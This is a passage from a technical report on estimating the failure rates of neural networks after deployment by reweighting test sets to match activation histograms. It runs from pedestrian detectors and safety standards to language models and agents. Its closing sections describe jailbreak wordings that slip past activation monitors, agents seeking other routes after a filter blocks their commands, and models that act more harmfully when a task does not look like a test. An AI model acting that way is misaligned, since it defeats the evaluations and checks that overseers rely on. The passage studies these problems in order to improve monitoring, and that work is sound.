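Jiao and colleagues measure how much a representation has lost by the average change in the probability of a positive answer:

$$b = \mathbb{E}_{op}\,\big|P_{test}(y=1 \mid z) - P_{op}(y=1 \mid z)\big|.$$

They show that the weighted estimate can be wrong by an amount that depends on $b$ even if the weights are exact. Their bound is for the logistic loss, which scores predicted probabilities. For the failure rate of a two-class classifier whose prediction depends only on $z$, the estimate's error is at most $b$. In the example with parked cars, the probability of a pedestrian given the activations rises from 1.9% to 5.5%, so $b$ is 3.6 percentage points, and the estimate is wrong by exactly that much.

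Computing $b$ requires operational labels. But Jiao and colleagues also prove that, under covariate shift, activations that are sufficient on the first distribution remain sufficient on the second, so $b$ is zero. An engineer can therefore check for problems before deployment by taking labelled test cases with similar activations and comparing their failure rates across streets, hours, weather conditions or any other recorded variable. In the example, a test set of 10,000 frames would have 90 failures among 9,000 frames from open roads and 100 among 1,000 frames beside parked cars. Because the activations are equal but the failure rates differ, matching will give the wrong failure rate as soon as the proportions of the two groups change.

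She can also test the procedure on a set drawn from the labelled cases, with equal numbers of both kinds of frame. She hides the labels and runs the re-evaluation as if the set were operational data. It estimates a failure rate of 1.9%, but the hidden labels give 5.5%. Repeating the test for every recorded condition shows which changes in the mix of frames the monitored neurons' activations reflect.

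Neither check works if nobody has recorded the condition that matters. In that case, only labelled spot checks from operation can reveal the problem.

Matching on more neurons, particularly from earlier layers, retains more information about the input. In the example, an early neuron that responded to parked cars would help. However, matching on more neurons also reduces the effective sample size. Domain-adversarial training weakens the disagreement bound, and it causes a problem here too. If that training included data from the operational setting, similar histograms in the affected layers reflect the training objective and are poor evidence that the network performs equally well in both settings.

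### Matching one neuron at a time

So far, $z$ has been the combination of all the monitored bins. Cheng and colleagues match less than this, since their definition of similarity is a separate condition for each neuron. Suppose two neurons are each either on or off, and the inputs divide as follows:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Share of test set | Share in operation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
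| on | on | 25% | 50% | 8% |
| off | off | 25% | 50% | 8% |
| on | off | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| off | on | 25% | 0% | 0% |

Each neuron is on for half the inputs in both columns, so the two pairs of histograms are identical, yet the failure rate is 4% on the test set and 8% in operation. The failure probability for each combination has not changed, so the condition for a correct result holds, but the method matches each neuron's histogram separately instead of matching how often each combination occurs. Removing the test cases in which the neurons disagree would give the correct failure rate, but the solver does not need to remove them to match the histograms.

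The two histograms are compatible with any failure rate in operation from 0% to 8%, depending on how often the neurons agree. Entropy balancing gives 4% because it keeps the weights as close to equal as possible. That is a reasonable default if the neurons vary together in operation as they did in the test, but it is not evidence that they do.

Johansson and colleagues describe a more extreme case. Inputs are points in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. The points are spread evenly over the upper left and lower right quarters in the first setting, and over the lower left and upper right quarters in the second. The two sets of points do not overlap, but each coordinate taken alone is evenly distributed over the same range in both settings. The correct answer is 1 if the second coordinate is positive. A classifier that answers 1 when the first coordinate is negative is always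 right in the first setting and always wrong in the second. Another classifier that uses the second coordinate is right in both. The two classifiers look equally good when compared using only histograms of each coordinate and labels from the first setting.

The obvious remedy is to count combinations. For 20 neurons with 16 bins each, there are 190 pairs of neurons and 256 joint bins per pair, which makes 48,640 counters. At four bytes each, they take up about 195 kilobytes, so storage is not a problem. The optimisation is harder because it has 97,280 inequalities, compared with 640 for single-neuron histograms. Each joint bin also holds only 0.4% of the inputs on average, or 39 of 10,000 test cases. With ε = 0.01, such a bin could become empty or more than triple in size without breaking any limit. A smaller ε is therefore needed, which requires more operational inputs and more removals.

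Matching pairs of neurons is not always enough either. Suppose three on/off neurons take all eight combinations equally often in the test set, but in operation they take only the four with an even number of neurons on, also equally often. Each pair still takes its four combinations equally often, so every pair histogram matches. If the network fails on 8% of inputs in those four combinations and never on the rest, the failure rate again doubles, from 4% in testing to 8% in operation. Counting every combination of 20 neurons would rule this out in principle, but even with on/off values there are about a million combinations, so most would contain no test case.

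Counting only the combinations that matter for failures requires fewer counts. An engineer can train a small decision tree on half of the labelled test cases to predict failure from the activations. The tree sorts inputs into perhaps ten groups using a few yes/no questions about several neurons at once, and the vehicle counts how many operational inputs fall in each group. The engineer measures each group's failure rate on the other half of the test cases. In the example with two neurons, the tree needs only two groups, one for agreement and one for disagreement. The tree has to be in place before operation, and the method works only for combinations that already led to failures in the test.

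As a general check, the vehicle can store the full list of bins for a small random sample of independent frames, one row per frame, and the engineer can train a classifier to tell these rows from the reshaped or reweighted test cases. If the classifier does better than chance on rows it has not seen, the combinations of activations still differ, even though the separate histograms match. In the example, ten rows would almost be enough to see the problem without a classifier. If the neurons agreed in only half the cases, as in the test set, all ten rows would show agreement in about one in a thousand samples of ten.

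### Cases that the test set lacks

Reweighting or removing test cases cannot add cases that the test set lacks. The weighting identity therefore requires the test set to cover every operational input. Johansson and colleagues use a slightly stronger condition, that the test density is at least some fixed positive value wherever operational inputs occur.

An ordinary distance between distributions is a poor guide to whether the original data cover the new setting. Johansson and colleagues compare two pairs of distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance based on the same kernels as kernel mean matching. In the first pair, the original data cover the new setting completely. In the second, a substantial part of the new setting lies outside the original data, yet the distance is smaller. They propose a measure that responds only to poor coverage. It is computed on the inputs for which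 the original density is below a threshold and the new density is at least as high, and it equals the new share of those inputs minus their original share. With a threshold of 0.2, the measure is 0 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second.

The same measure is easy to compute for a histogram. The engineer finds the bins that hold fewer than, say, 20 test cases and whose share of operational inputs is at least as large as their share of test cases, then adds up the differences between the two shares. A bin with 5% of operational inputs and no test cases adds 5 percentage points to the total.

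Reshaping detects missing support only if the missing share exceeds ε. If the empty bin receives 0.8% of operational inputs and ε is 0.01, the solver still finds a match, but the new failure rate contains no information about those inputs. If the network fails on half of them, they add 0.4 percentage points to the true failure rate, which is a serious omission when the target is 1%. Weighting by density ratios can hide the gap completely, because the software assigns weights only to existing test cases and the empty bin has none. An engineer should therefore list the nearly empty bins separately, whatever the solver returns.

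When the solver finds no match, this can reveal that the test set lacks a combination of activations that occurs in operation, even if no histogram bin is empty. Suppose every test case has two neurons either both on or both off, with 50 cases of each kind. In operation, the first neuron is on for 70% of inputs and the second for 30%. Both neurons are on equally often in any subset of the test cases, so no subset can come within 1 percentage point of both targets. At least 40% of operational inputs must have the first neuron on and the second off, which never happens in the test set. The engineer can work this out from the two neurons' separate histograms, without storing the activations for each operational input.

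The search for a match can also fail because the list of removable cases is too short, the required minimum size of the set is too large, or the test set is too small for whole cases to produce the right shares. To separate these causes from missing support, the engineer can drop the minimum size and allow any non-negative weights on all the test cases. If no such weights bring the histograms within ε, the test set lacks something that operation contains, unless the mismatch comes from sampling noise in the operational histograms. She can then raise ε gradually until a solution appears. In the example, this happens at 20 points, and the last limits to be met are those on the "on" and "off" bins of both neurons, so she knows where to look.

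A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because every histogram can match even when the test set covers none of the operational inputs, as in the square described by Johansson and colleagues. Fog can also produce the same activations as a clear, empty street. A monitor that stores familiar combinations of activations as boxes or on/off patterns can detect the combinations missing from the square's test set, but it can't detect fog that produces familiar activations.

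Missing support can be fixed by labelling operational inputs from the empty bin, which may take fewer labels than expected. Suppose 5% of operational inputs fall in that bin and the engineer labels a random sample of 100 of them. The estimated failure rate in the bin then has a standard deviation of at most 5 percentage points. Because the bin holds only 5% of operational inputs, this adds at most 0.25 points to the standard deviation of the estimated overall rate.

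### Faults in sensors and data pipelines

Activations can also change because the equipment records the same world differently. Suppose a vehicle drives only by day, and a faulty exposure setting darkens half of its images until they produce the same activations as night images. Matching then counts half the pedestrians as night cases and averages the day and night miss rates, which gives (0.5% + 4%)/2, or 2.25%. We can't tell from the old night cases whether this estimate is too high or too low. It could be too high because real nights also bring glare from headlights, or too low because the darkened images may have lost details that a correctly exposed night image retains.

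Leest and colleagues tested this kind of confusion with a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will not renew their subscriptions. They used ordinary input variables and an ensemble of decision trees, not activations and a neural network, but the weighting rests on the same assumption. They created three situations. In the first, they sampled inactive customers more often to simulate a real drop in activity. In the second, a failed join (a step that combines two database tables) replaced the activity data of a random half of the customers with zeros. The third combined both.

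For each situation, they estimated the model's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted departures that are correct with the share of actual departures that the model finds. The first estimate assumed no change from the reference data, and the second weighted the reference cases to match the new inputs. The third used optimal transport, which here pairs each new case with a labelled reference case and copies its label. The table gives each estimate's average distance from the true score over 30 draws.

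| Situation | Assuming no change | Weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less active customers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Weighting was almost exact when the customers had changed, but after the data fault it was worse than assuming no change at all. In the reference data, customers with zero recorded activity really were inactive and likely to leave. After the failed join, many customers with zero recorded activity were as active as ever. Weighting increased the influence of the inactive reference customers, so it represented a population with far more inactive customers than there really were. The probability of leaving given the recorded values had changed, although the probability given the true values had not. Optimal transport assumes instead that the recorded values have changed and the outcomes have not,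 and it did well only where that was true.

This demonstration used one model and a severe fault, and weighting did better in the main experiments. Leest and colleagues added simulated faults to twelve public datasets with differences between populations, and to data on subscriptions, taxi trips and loans. The faults included missing values, outdated values and changed conversions. They report 30 comparisons of average error across different data, faults and performance measures. Weighting had a smaller error than assuming no change in 26 of them, an equal error in one and a larger error in three. The population had also changed in these experiments, so correcting for that change often reduced the error by more than misreading the fault increased it. In the worst of the three exceptions, the subscription model had outdated activity data, and weighting misestimated its F1 score by 17.0 points,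 compared with 11.4 for assuming no change.

Their method treats the two kinds of change separately. It first reproduces the fault on the labelled reference data, for example by deleting values at the rate seen in operation and filling the gaps as the live system does. It then weights the cases using only variables the fault has not affected, and runs the model on the altered data. For the subscription model with missing values, the average error in estimated accuracy was 3.0 points, compared with 4.9 for weighting alone and 13.5 for assuming no change.

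An engineer could do the same with a camera. She would darken the labelled daytime test images as the faulty exposure setting does, run the network on them again, and count the misses. She could find the true mix of day and night from the clock, or from activations in vehicles without the fault. This takes more work than matching histograms, and the artificial darkening has to resemble the real fault.

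Activations alone cannot show whether an image is dark because the street was dark or because the camera underexposed it, so the vehicle has to record data about its equipment. Leest and colleagues use records that many data systems already keep, such as whether a join succeeded, how old a value is and which version of a program produced it. A camera's equivalents are the firmware version, the exposure time, the date of the last calibration and any warning of a dirty lens. If the histograms shift on the day of a software update, or in only one batch of cameras, the engineer should suspect the equipment before reweighting anything. Photographing a fixed test chart at the depot would settle many cases, because the chart does not change with the season.

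The experiments assumed that someone had identified the faults correctly. When Leest and colleagues combined four faults and gave the method only some of them, its errors grew as more faults were left out. With at least one fault identified, it still had a lower average error than weighting did for every combination of dataset and performance measure. However, in an illustration that followed the subscription model over twelve weeks, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The fall was present even without the simulated faults, and the share of customers who left had nearly doubled since the week before. Leest and colleagues could not establish the cause. The labels that revealed the fall took 37 days to arrive.

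## Using a re-estimated figure in a safety decision

An operator usually has to act on a re-estimated figure before there are operational labels to check it against. Suppose the detector in the day and night example is allowed to miss at most 1% of pedestrians. It passed its original test with a miss rate of 0.85%, but the re-estimated rate is 2.6%. That is reason enough to investigate, and probably to restrict the service in the meantime, even though it doesn't prove that the detector misses 2.6% of the pedestrians it meets.

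### Comparing the figure with its target

The operator should first rule out a measurement fault, such as histograms from another version of the network or a batch of cameras producing badly exposed images. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 requires manufacturers to link SPI data to the configuration they came from, which makes a version mix-up easy to spot. They also call for a root cause analysis of every SPI violation, because the right response depends on the cause. For example, a dirty lens needs cleaning, while longer nights may call for a timetable change.

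How fast the operator has to respond depends on the size of the fleet and the increase in risk. If a fleet passes 10,000 pedestrians a day, a rise in the miss rate from 0.85% to 2.6% means 175 additional misses a day. A trial with two vehicles that pass 100 pedestrians a day would have fewer than two additional misses a day.

| Result of the re-evaluation | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| All plausible values are below the target | continue, and label a small random sample as a check |
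| The plausible values include the target | label cases from the bins that contribute most to the figure, and restrict service in those conditions if a miss could injure someone |
| All plausible values are above the target | restrict the service at once, or withdraw it if no restriction is enough |
| No match exists | treat the failure rate in the new conditions as unknown, avoid them, and label cases from the empty bins |

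The operator can calculate how far to restrict the service. The miss rate stays within 1% only if the service passes at most one in seven of its pedestrians at night. If the daytime service is unchanged, the operator has to cut the number of pedestrians passed at night by about 89%.

The operator could also reach one in seven by adding daytime trips without cancelling any night trips. The average would then meet its target, although the detector would miss just as many pedestrians at night as before. Setting a separate target for each condition prevents this. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* describes such targets for an aircraft that steers itself along the runway on the ground. The overall limit is one departure from the side of the runway per million taxi operations. For a context that makes up 10% of operations (dusk, a wet runway and poor visibility), the paper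 derives a limit of one per 100,000. Departures in this context alone could then reach the overall limit, so a real limit would have to be stricter.

The operator should fix the bins, the neurons, ε and the response to each result before release. Otherwise, someone who dislikes the first figure can widen ε or choose other neurons until the network passes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) places this planning in the deployment stage, where developers write an update strategy that defines what to do immediately after an alert, how to assess its impact and how to correct the problem.

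### Monitoring after release in the safety standards

The third edition of UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It distinguishes lagging indicators, such as accidents, from leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, which can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. Ratiu and colleagues report that the standard does not accept lagging indicators alone. It also highly recommends comparing the predictions of leading indicators with later results and recalibrating the indicators.

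A re-estimated miss rate is a leading indicator in this scheme. Cheng and colleagues describe their method as "a leading measure on the level of a machine-learned component". Its main limitation is that it measures only the component, which is one part of a vehicle.

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. ISO (2022) defines its subject, the safety of the intended functionality, as the absence of unreasonable risk from an inadequate specification or inadequate performance. A detector that works as built but misses too many pedestrians at night is one example. The 2022 edition added a clause on the period after customers start using the function (ISO, 2022, foreword). The clause covers what to observe in the field and how to evaluate and resolve the issues found.

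Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, explain that ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The standard aims to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Re-evaluation helps mainly with the known ones. For example, it can show that night-time pedestrians, a recognised weakness of the detector, have become more common. It helps less with unknown hazards, because a hazard that nobody has tested appears at best as a bin with no test data.

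The newest of the three documents, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), addresses the risk that errors by AI elements make the whole vehicle behave unsafely. According to ISO's list of contents, the clause on operation includes periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, collection of field data, evaluation of field risk, countermeasures, and retraining followed by new validation and approval. A re-estimated SPI could contribute to the re-evaluation. The document does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so an engineer who uses matched activations would have to justify them in the safety case.

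Field data can also spoil the test set. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual industrial cycle, in which a manufacturer finds wrong predictions in production, sends them for labelling, retrains the network and deploys it again. Suppose an engineer adds 200 such misses to the test set of 10,000 pedestrians, of which the network missed 85. The miss rate rises from 0.85% to 2.8%, only because the new cases were all chosen for being misses. She should keep them in a separate set or weight them by how they were selected. Cases used for retraining should not remain in the test set.

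Reviews of safety monitoring also warn against treating a shift as a failure. Ferreira and colleagues point out that unusual inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous, and they recommend judging a monitor by how well it detects wrong predictions.

Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to distinguish three sources of error. A Chinese sign lies outside the operating conditions of a vehicle designed for Europe. A rare European sign lies within them but may appear in too few training images. The network may also fail to learn a sign because of how developers set up the training. Re-evaluation deals best with this last source, provided that the test set contains enough examples of the sign to measure how often the network misreads it. The test set probably also has too few examples of the rare sign, and it has none of the Chinese sign.

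### How many cases a rare failure requires

So far the targets have been around 1%, but a safety argument may need a much lower rate. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 cases without a failure, counted after reshaping. If reshaping keeps 41% of the test set, as in the two-bin example, the original set must contain about 73,000 cases. The day and night example keeps only 17%, so it would need about 177,000.

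A single failure makes the task considerably harder:

| Failures among the remaining cases | Remaining cases needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 | Original test set, if reshaping keeps 41% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 73,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 | 116,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 154,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 | 256,000 |

A network that only just meets the target will usually fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, it has a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a failure. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

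Weighting keeps all the test cases, but this doesn't make the bound any tighter when the network has not failed. Let $w_{max}$ be the largest weight, $R_{test}$ the true failure rate under test conditions, and $z$ the combination of bins. If the weights are right and each combination has kept its failure rate, then

$$R_{op} = \sum_z w(z)\,P(F \mid z)\,p_{test}(z) \;\le\; w_{max}\,R_{test} \;\le\; \frac{3\,w_{max}}{n},$$

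where the last step holds with 95% confidence. Suppose the network had missed none of the 10,000 pedestrians in the day and night example. The largest weight is 6, so the bound is 0.18%. Putting the effective sample size of 2,650 into $3/n$ would give 0.11%, which is too low. The reason is that only 1,000 of the test cases come from the night. A network with a night-time miss rate of 0.3% would have about a 5% chance of missing none of them, and with 60% of pedestrians at night, that rate alone contributes 0.18%.

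### What the bound leaves out

The bound $3/n$ accounts only for chance in which failures the remaining test cases contain. Sampling noise in the operational histogram adds further uncertainty, which hardly matters for a well-filled bin but can be large for a sparse one. With 5,300 independent inputs, a bin with a true share of 0.2% receives about 11 of them, give or take three, so a weight based on that count could easily be wrong by 30%.

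The solver's choice among equally small sets of removals matters more. Take a two-bin test set of 75,000 cases with the same proportions as before, but with only one failure, which is in bin A. The solver keeps about 31,000 cases, including 27% of bin A. The upper bound is 0.96 in 10,000 if the solver removes the failure, so the network passes, but 1.5 in 10,000 if it keeps the failure, so the network fails. The engineer can avoid depending on the solver's choice by computing the bound from all 75,000 cases and multiplying it by the largest weight, 2.5, which gives 1.6 in 10,000.

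Failed assumptions can outweigh both. Suppose 0.5% of operational inputs show fog, the test set has none, and the network fails on 2% of those foggy inputs. Fog then causes 1 failure in 10,000 inputs, which uses up the entire allowance, and testing more clear-weather cases would not reveal it. The same is true of a condition that makes failure more likely without changing the activations.

Repeating the calculation does not remove these errors. Every monthly re-estimate uses the same labelled test cases, so if the original test was lucky, every later figure will be too optimistic. The cases also have to be independent. If 30,000 frames show only 300 different pedestrians, with 100 frames each, the network has effectively been tested on 300 people. Even if it misses none of them, the test shows only that it misses fewer than about 1% of pedestrians.

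### From the network's errors to harm

Even an exact miss rate does not measure how often injuries occur. *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (O'Brien, Goble and colleagues, 2019) separates task failures from harmful failures in a simulated robot task. A small network moved a robot towards a goal while an obstacle crossed its path. A run counted as a task failure if the robot avoided the obstacle but did not reach the goal, and as a harmful failure if it hit the obstacle. In 100,000 runs with evenly spread conditions, the robot succeeded in 90.35%, failed harmlessly in 4.18% and collided in 5.47%.

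They then predicted these shares for four other mixes of conditions by reweighting, much as an engineer would reweight a test set. They based the weights on the conditions themselves (the obstacle's speed and starting time, and the distance to the goal), divided into 1,000 cells, rather than on activations. All the predictions were within 2 percentage points of the results of new simulations. The predictions were less accurate when the new conditions followed a bell curve, and O'Brien and colleagues expect smaller cells to help, just as narrower bins would. They suggest that weather records could supply the new mix for a vehicle tested in Palo Alto and deployed in Seattle. An engineer who already knows how the conditions have changed may therefore not need activations. But their derivation assumes that the recorded conditions fully determine the outcome, which they acknowledge is not true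 of camera images.

All the collisions happened when the goal was far away, so a safety function was added to give the network a slightly nearer goal. Collisions fell to 0.007%, or seven in 100,000 new runs. Harmful failures became about 700 times rarer, but the overall failure rate only halved, from 9.65% to 4.81%. An engineer who watched only the overall rate would have missed most of the improvement. A prediction error of up to 2 percentage points would also be far too large to check a collision rate of 0.007%.

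Whether a missed pedestrian is harmed depends on how long the detector misses them. Suppose a vehicle has 20 frames to detect a pedestrian in time to stop, and the detector misses 1% of frames. If the misses are independent, it practically never misses the same person 20 times in a row. But if it misses the 1% of pedestrians who wear dark coats in every frame, the vehicle fails to detect one person in a hundred in time. The miss rate per frame is the same in both cases, so a better SPI here would be the share of pedestrians still undetected when the vehicle has to start braking.

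The effect of a re-estimated figure also depends on the other safeguards. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* uses a diagram that places barriers between an initial fault and an accident. In the taxiing example, these include runtime monitoring, redundancy, switching to another form of perception, and emergency braking. Each barrier has its own target, derived from the target for accidents. A change in the inputs can weaken several barriers at once.

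Suppose a fleet has to brake for 10,000 pedestrians. The main camera misses 85 of them with the test mix, and 260 if 60% of them are encountered at night. If a LiDAR backup misses 1% of the pedestrians that the camera missed, by day and by night, the number missed by both sensors also triples, from about 0.9 to 2.6. If the backup is instead a second camera that misses 1% of the pedestrians the first one missed by day but 20% of those it missed at night, the number missed by both rises from about 8 to 48. The whole system's miss rate then grows almost sixfold, although the first camera's only triples. An engineer can calculate this by reweighting if the test set has both cameras' results for the same pedestrians.

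The severity of a miss also matters, because missing a pedestrian in front of a fast vehicle may be fatal, while missing one on the far pavement may have no consequences. Separate miss rates for different distances and speeds take this into account, but each rate is then based on fewer cases.

The response to an alarm can also cause harm. Lin and Lee (2025), in *Monitor and Recover*, criticise systems that stop making decisions whenever they detect a shift, because needless alarms can cause alarm fatigue and doing nothing is a poor outcome if no person can take over. They prefer to monitor the safety property itself, for instance by predicting a vehicle's path and checking whether it will violate a safety rule. On simulated vehicles, their monitor caught most violations in time even after a shift. Such a monitor could complement a re-estimate because it reacts within a single journey, while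 a histogram needs many inputs.

### Why a re-estimate can warn earlier than accident counts

Serious accidents are too rare to reveal most changes quickly. Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 hours a month and has one accident per million hours, or one every ten months on average. The accident rate then triples. The operator would need about two and a half years of accident counts to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. A change in the activation histograms could be visible within days if the vehicles supply enough independent inputs.

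A long period without accidents can also hide a growing risk. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* describes what aviation experts call practical drift. For example, an airport may allow a taxiing aircraft to stray further from the centre line so that more aircraft can use the runway. If no accident follows, the change seems harmless, and other safeguards may be loosened too. The system then operates at a higher risk than the authorities approved, even though its accident record has not worsened.

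A re-estimate cannot replace accident counts, because it only recombines failures from the old test. It would not show a new kind of failure, a planner that reacts too late to a correct detection, or worn brakes. Counts of accidents and near misses reflect all of these causes, as well as ones nobody has thought of.

The two kinds of evidence can also be used to check each other. Ratiu and colleagues propose meta-SPIs, which measure whether the SPIs work. One of them records losses that occur although no SPI for a lower-level part of the safety case has crossed its threshold. If a vehicle injures someone at night while the re-estimated miss rate is within its target, the operator should ask why the re-estimate did not show a problem. Labelled spot checks provide the same kind of evidence much sooner. If the re-estimates were correct, a spot check would give a higher miss rate than the re-estimate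 about half the time. Six in a row would be higher by chance only about once in 64 times, so such a run would suggest that the re-estimates are too low.

### Language models

The weighting identity applies to large language models, which are neural networks that generate text, just as it does to pedestrians. The inputs to these models also change after release. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 0.4% of medical questions and 0.02% of other requests. If 5% of the test set is medical, the measured rate of dangerous answers is 0.039%. If medical questions rise to 20% of requests in use, the rate becomes 0.096%.

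The evidence for matching activations does not show how well it would work for a language model, because none of the three studies below matched such a model's test set to activations from real use. Cheng and colleagues restricted their method to feed-forward networks and tested it only on handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues weighted test sets for two language tasks, but used properties of the text and the network's outputs rather than activations. Asgari and colleagues used activations to choose test cases for models that classify program code.

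Several parts of the method would have to change for a language model, which produces a set of activations for every token rather than one per image as a camera network does. If the recording program counted every token, a document of 10,000 tokens would count as much as a hundred short questions. It should therefore record one value per neuron for each request, for example the activation at the last token of the user's message. The guaranteed range also needs a different calculation, because attention layers multiply activations by one another instead of by fixed weights. Open-ended outer bins remove the need for this calculation.

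Many services put their own instructions before each user's message. If the developer tested the model without these instructions, the activations in operation may differ from those in testing even when users ask the same questions. The developer should add the instructions to the test cases and run them again before comparing histograms, and should also rescore the answers, since the instructions may change the answers too.

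Failures are also harder to count because a language model may choose its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a safe answer once and a dangerous one the next time. The loss for a test case is then a probability, which the developer can estimate by running the case several times. But repeated answers to the same request are not independent cases. Suppose a test of 3,000 requests, with ten answers each, produces no failures. If the dangerous answers come from an unusual kind of request that makes up 1 in 1,000 of the traffic, there is a 5% chance that the test contains no requests of that kind. The bound for such failures is therefore 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000, even though the model has given 30,000 answers.

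Some users also look for failures on purpose. Ferreira and colleagues describe deliberately altered inputs as a separate threat to perception systems, and one likely to fool general-purpose monitors. The same concern applies to language models. Once someone publishes a wording that makes a model give dangerous answers, thousands of people can copy it. If the monitored neurons respond to that wording as they do to harmless requests, the histograms stay the same while the failure rate rises.

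If the developer is allowed to store and read some real requests, labeling a random sample of them is simpler than matching activations. Matching makes more sense where the text has to stay on a customer's device or a hospital's own computers. Even there, a program could count requests by topic instead.

### Agents whose actions change their inputs

An agent is a language model that acts in several steps, for instance by editing files, running a program and reading the result. Each action affects the agent's next input. If it introduces an error at step 3, its input at step 4 includes the resulting error messages. The same happens to some extent with a car. If it brakes late, its sensors detect the pedestrian at closer range.

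Suppose a developer adds a filter that blocks some of an agent's commands. The inputs can then no longer be treated as separate from the network's behaviour, because the agent encounters more refusals and tries other routes. Its activations change even though the users' requests have not. Test runs recorded without the filter may contain no examples of what the agent does after a refusal, and reweighting those runs cannot supply them.

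Weighting individual steps also does not account for how the steps depend on each other, while weighting whole runs quickly produces extreme weights. If each of a run's 20 observations is 1.2 times as likely in operation as in the test, given everything before it, the run's weight is $1.2^{20}$, or about 38.

O'Brien and colleagues avoid this problem by weighting only the starting conditions. Their network chose a movement every second for up to 100 seconds, and its choices determined where the robot was next. They treated each complete run as one case and described it by the goal and the obstacle's speed and starting time, none of which the robot could influence. A developer could similarly compare an agent's activations on the user's first request, then run each test task to the end and score the result. This works only if the test environment responds as the real one does. After any change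 to the agent or its safeguards, the developer has to run the tasks again, as O'Brien and colleagues did after adding their safety function.

### Models that behave differently in a test

A language model may also behave differently when a prompt contains signs of a test, such as an invented company name or an unusually tidy problem. The inputs in testing and operation must then differ, since the same input produces the same distribution of answers. In principle, this is a covariate shift in which the test set lacks some operational inputs.

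Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 0.01% of tasks that look like tests and in 1% of tasks that do not. Every test task looks like a test, and no operational task does. If the monitored neurons do not respond to this difference, the test and operational histograms can match perfectly, and the re-estimated rate is then 0.01%, a hundred times too low. If one neuron does respond, the operational tasks fall in a bin with no test cases, so matching fails and the developer at least learns that the test does not represent real use.

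A test set that includes some realistic tasks can give a correct figure, but it may waste most of the labelled tasks. If 500 of 10,000 test tasks look real and all the operational tasks do, each of the 500 gets a weight of 20 and the other 9,500 get zero, so they add nothing to the estimate. The developer should expect about five harmful actions in the 500, so the estimate would be near 1% but very uncertain. Building tests from real requests and real files would make better use of the labelling effort. The developer can then train a classifier to tell the activations of test tasks from those of operational tasks. If the classifier succeeds on tasks it was not trained on, the model has access to the same difference, though this does not show that the difference affects its behaviour.
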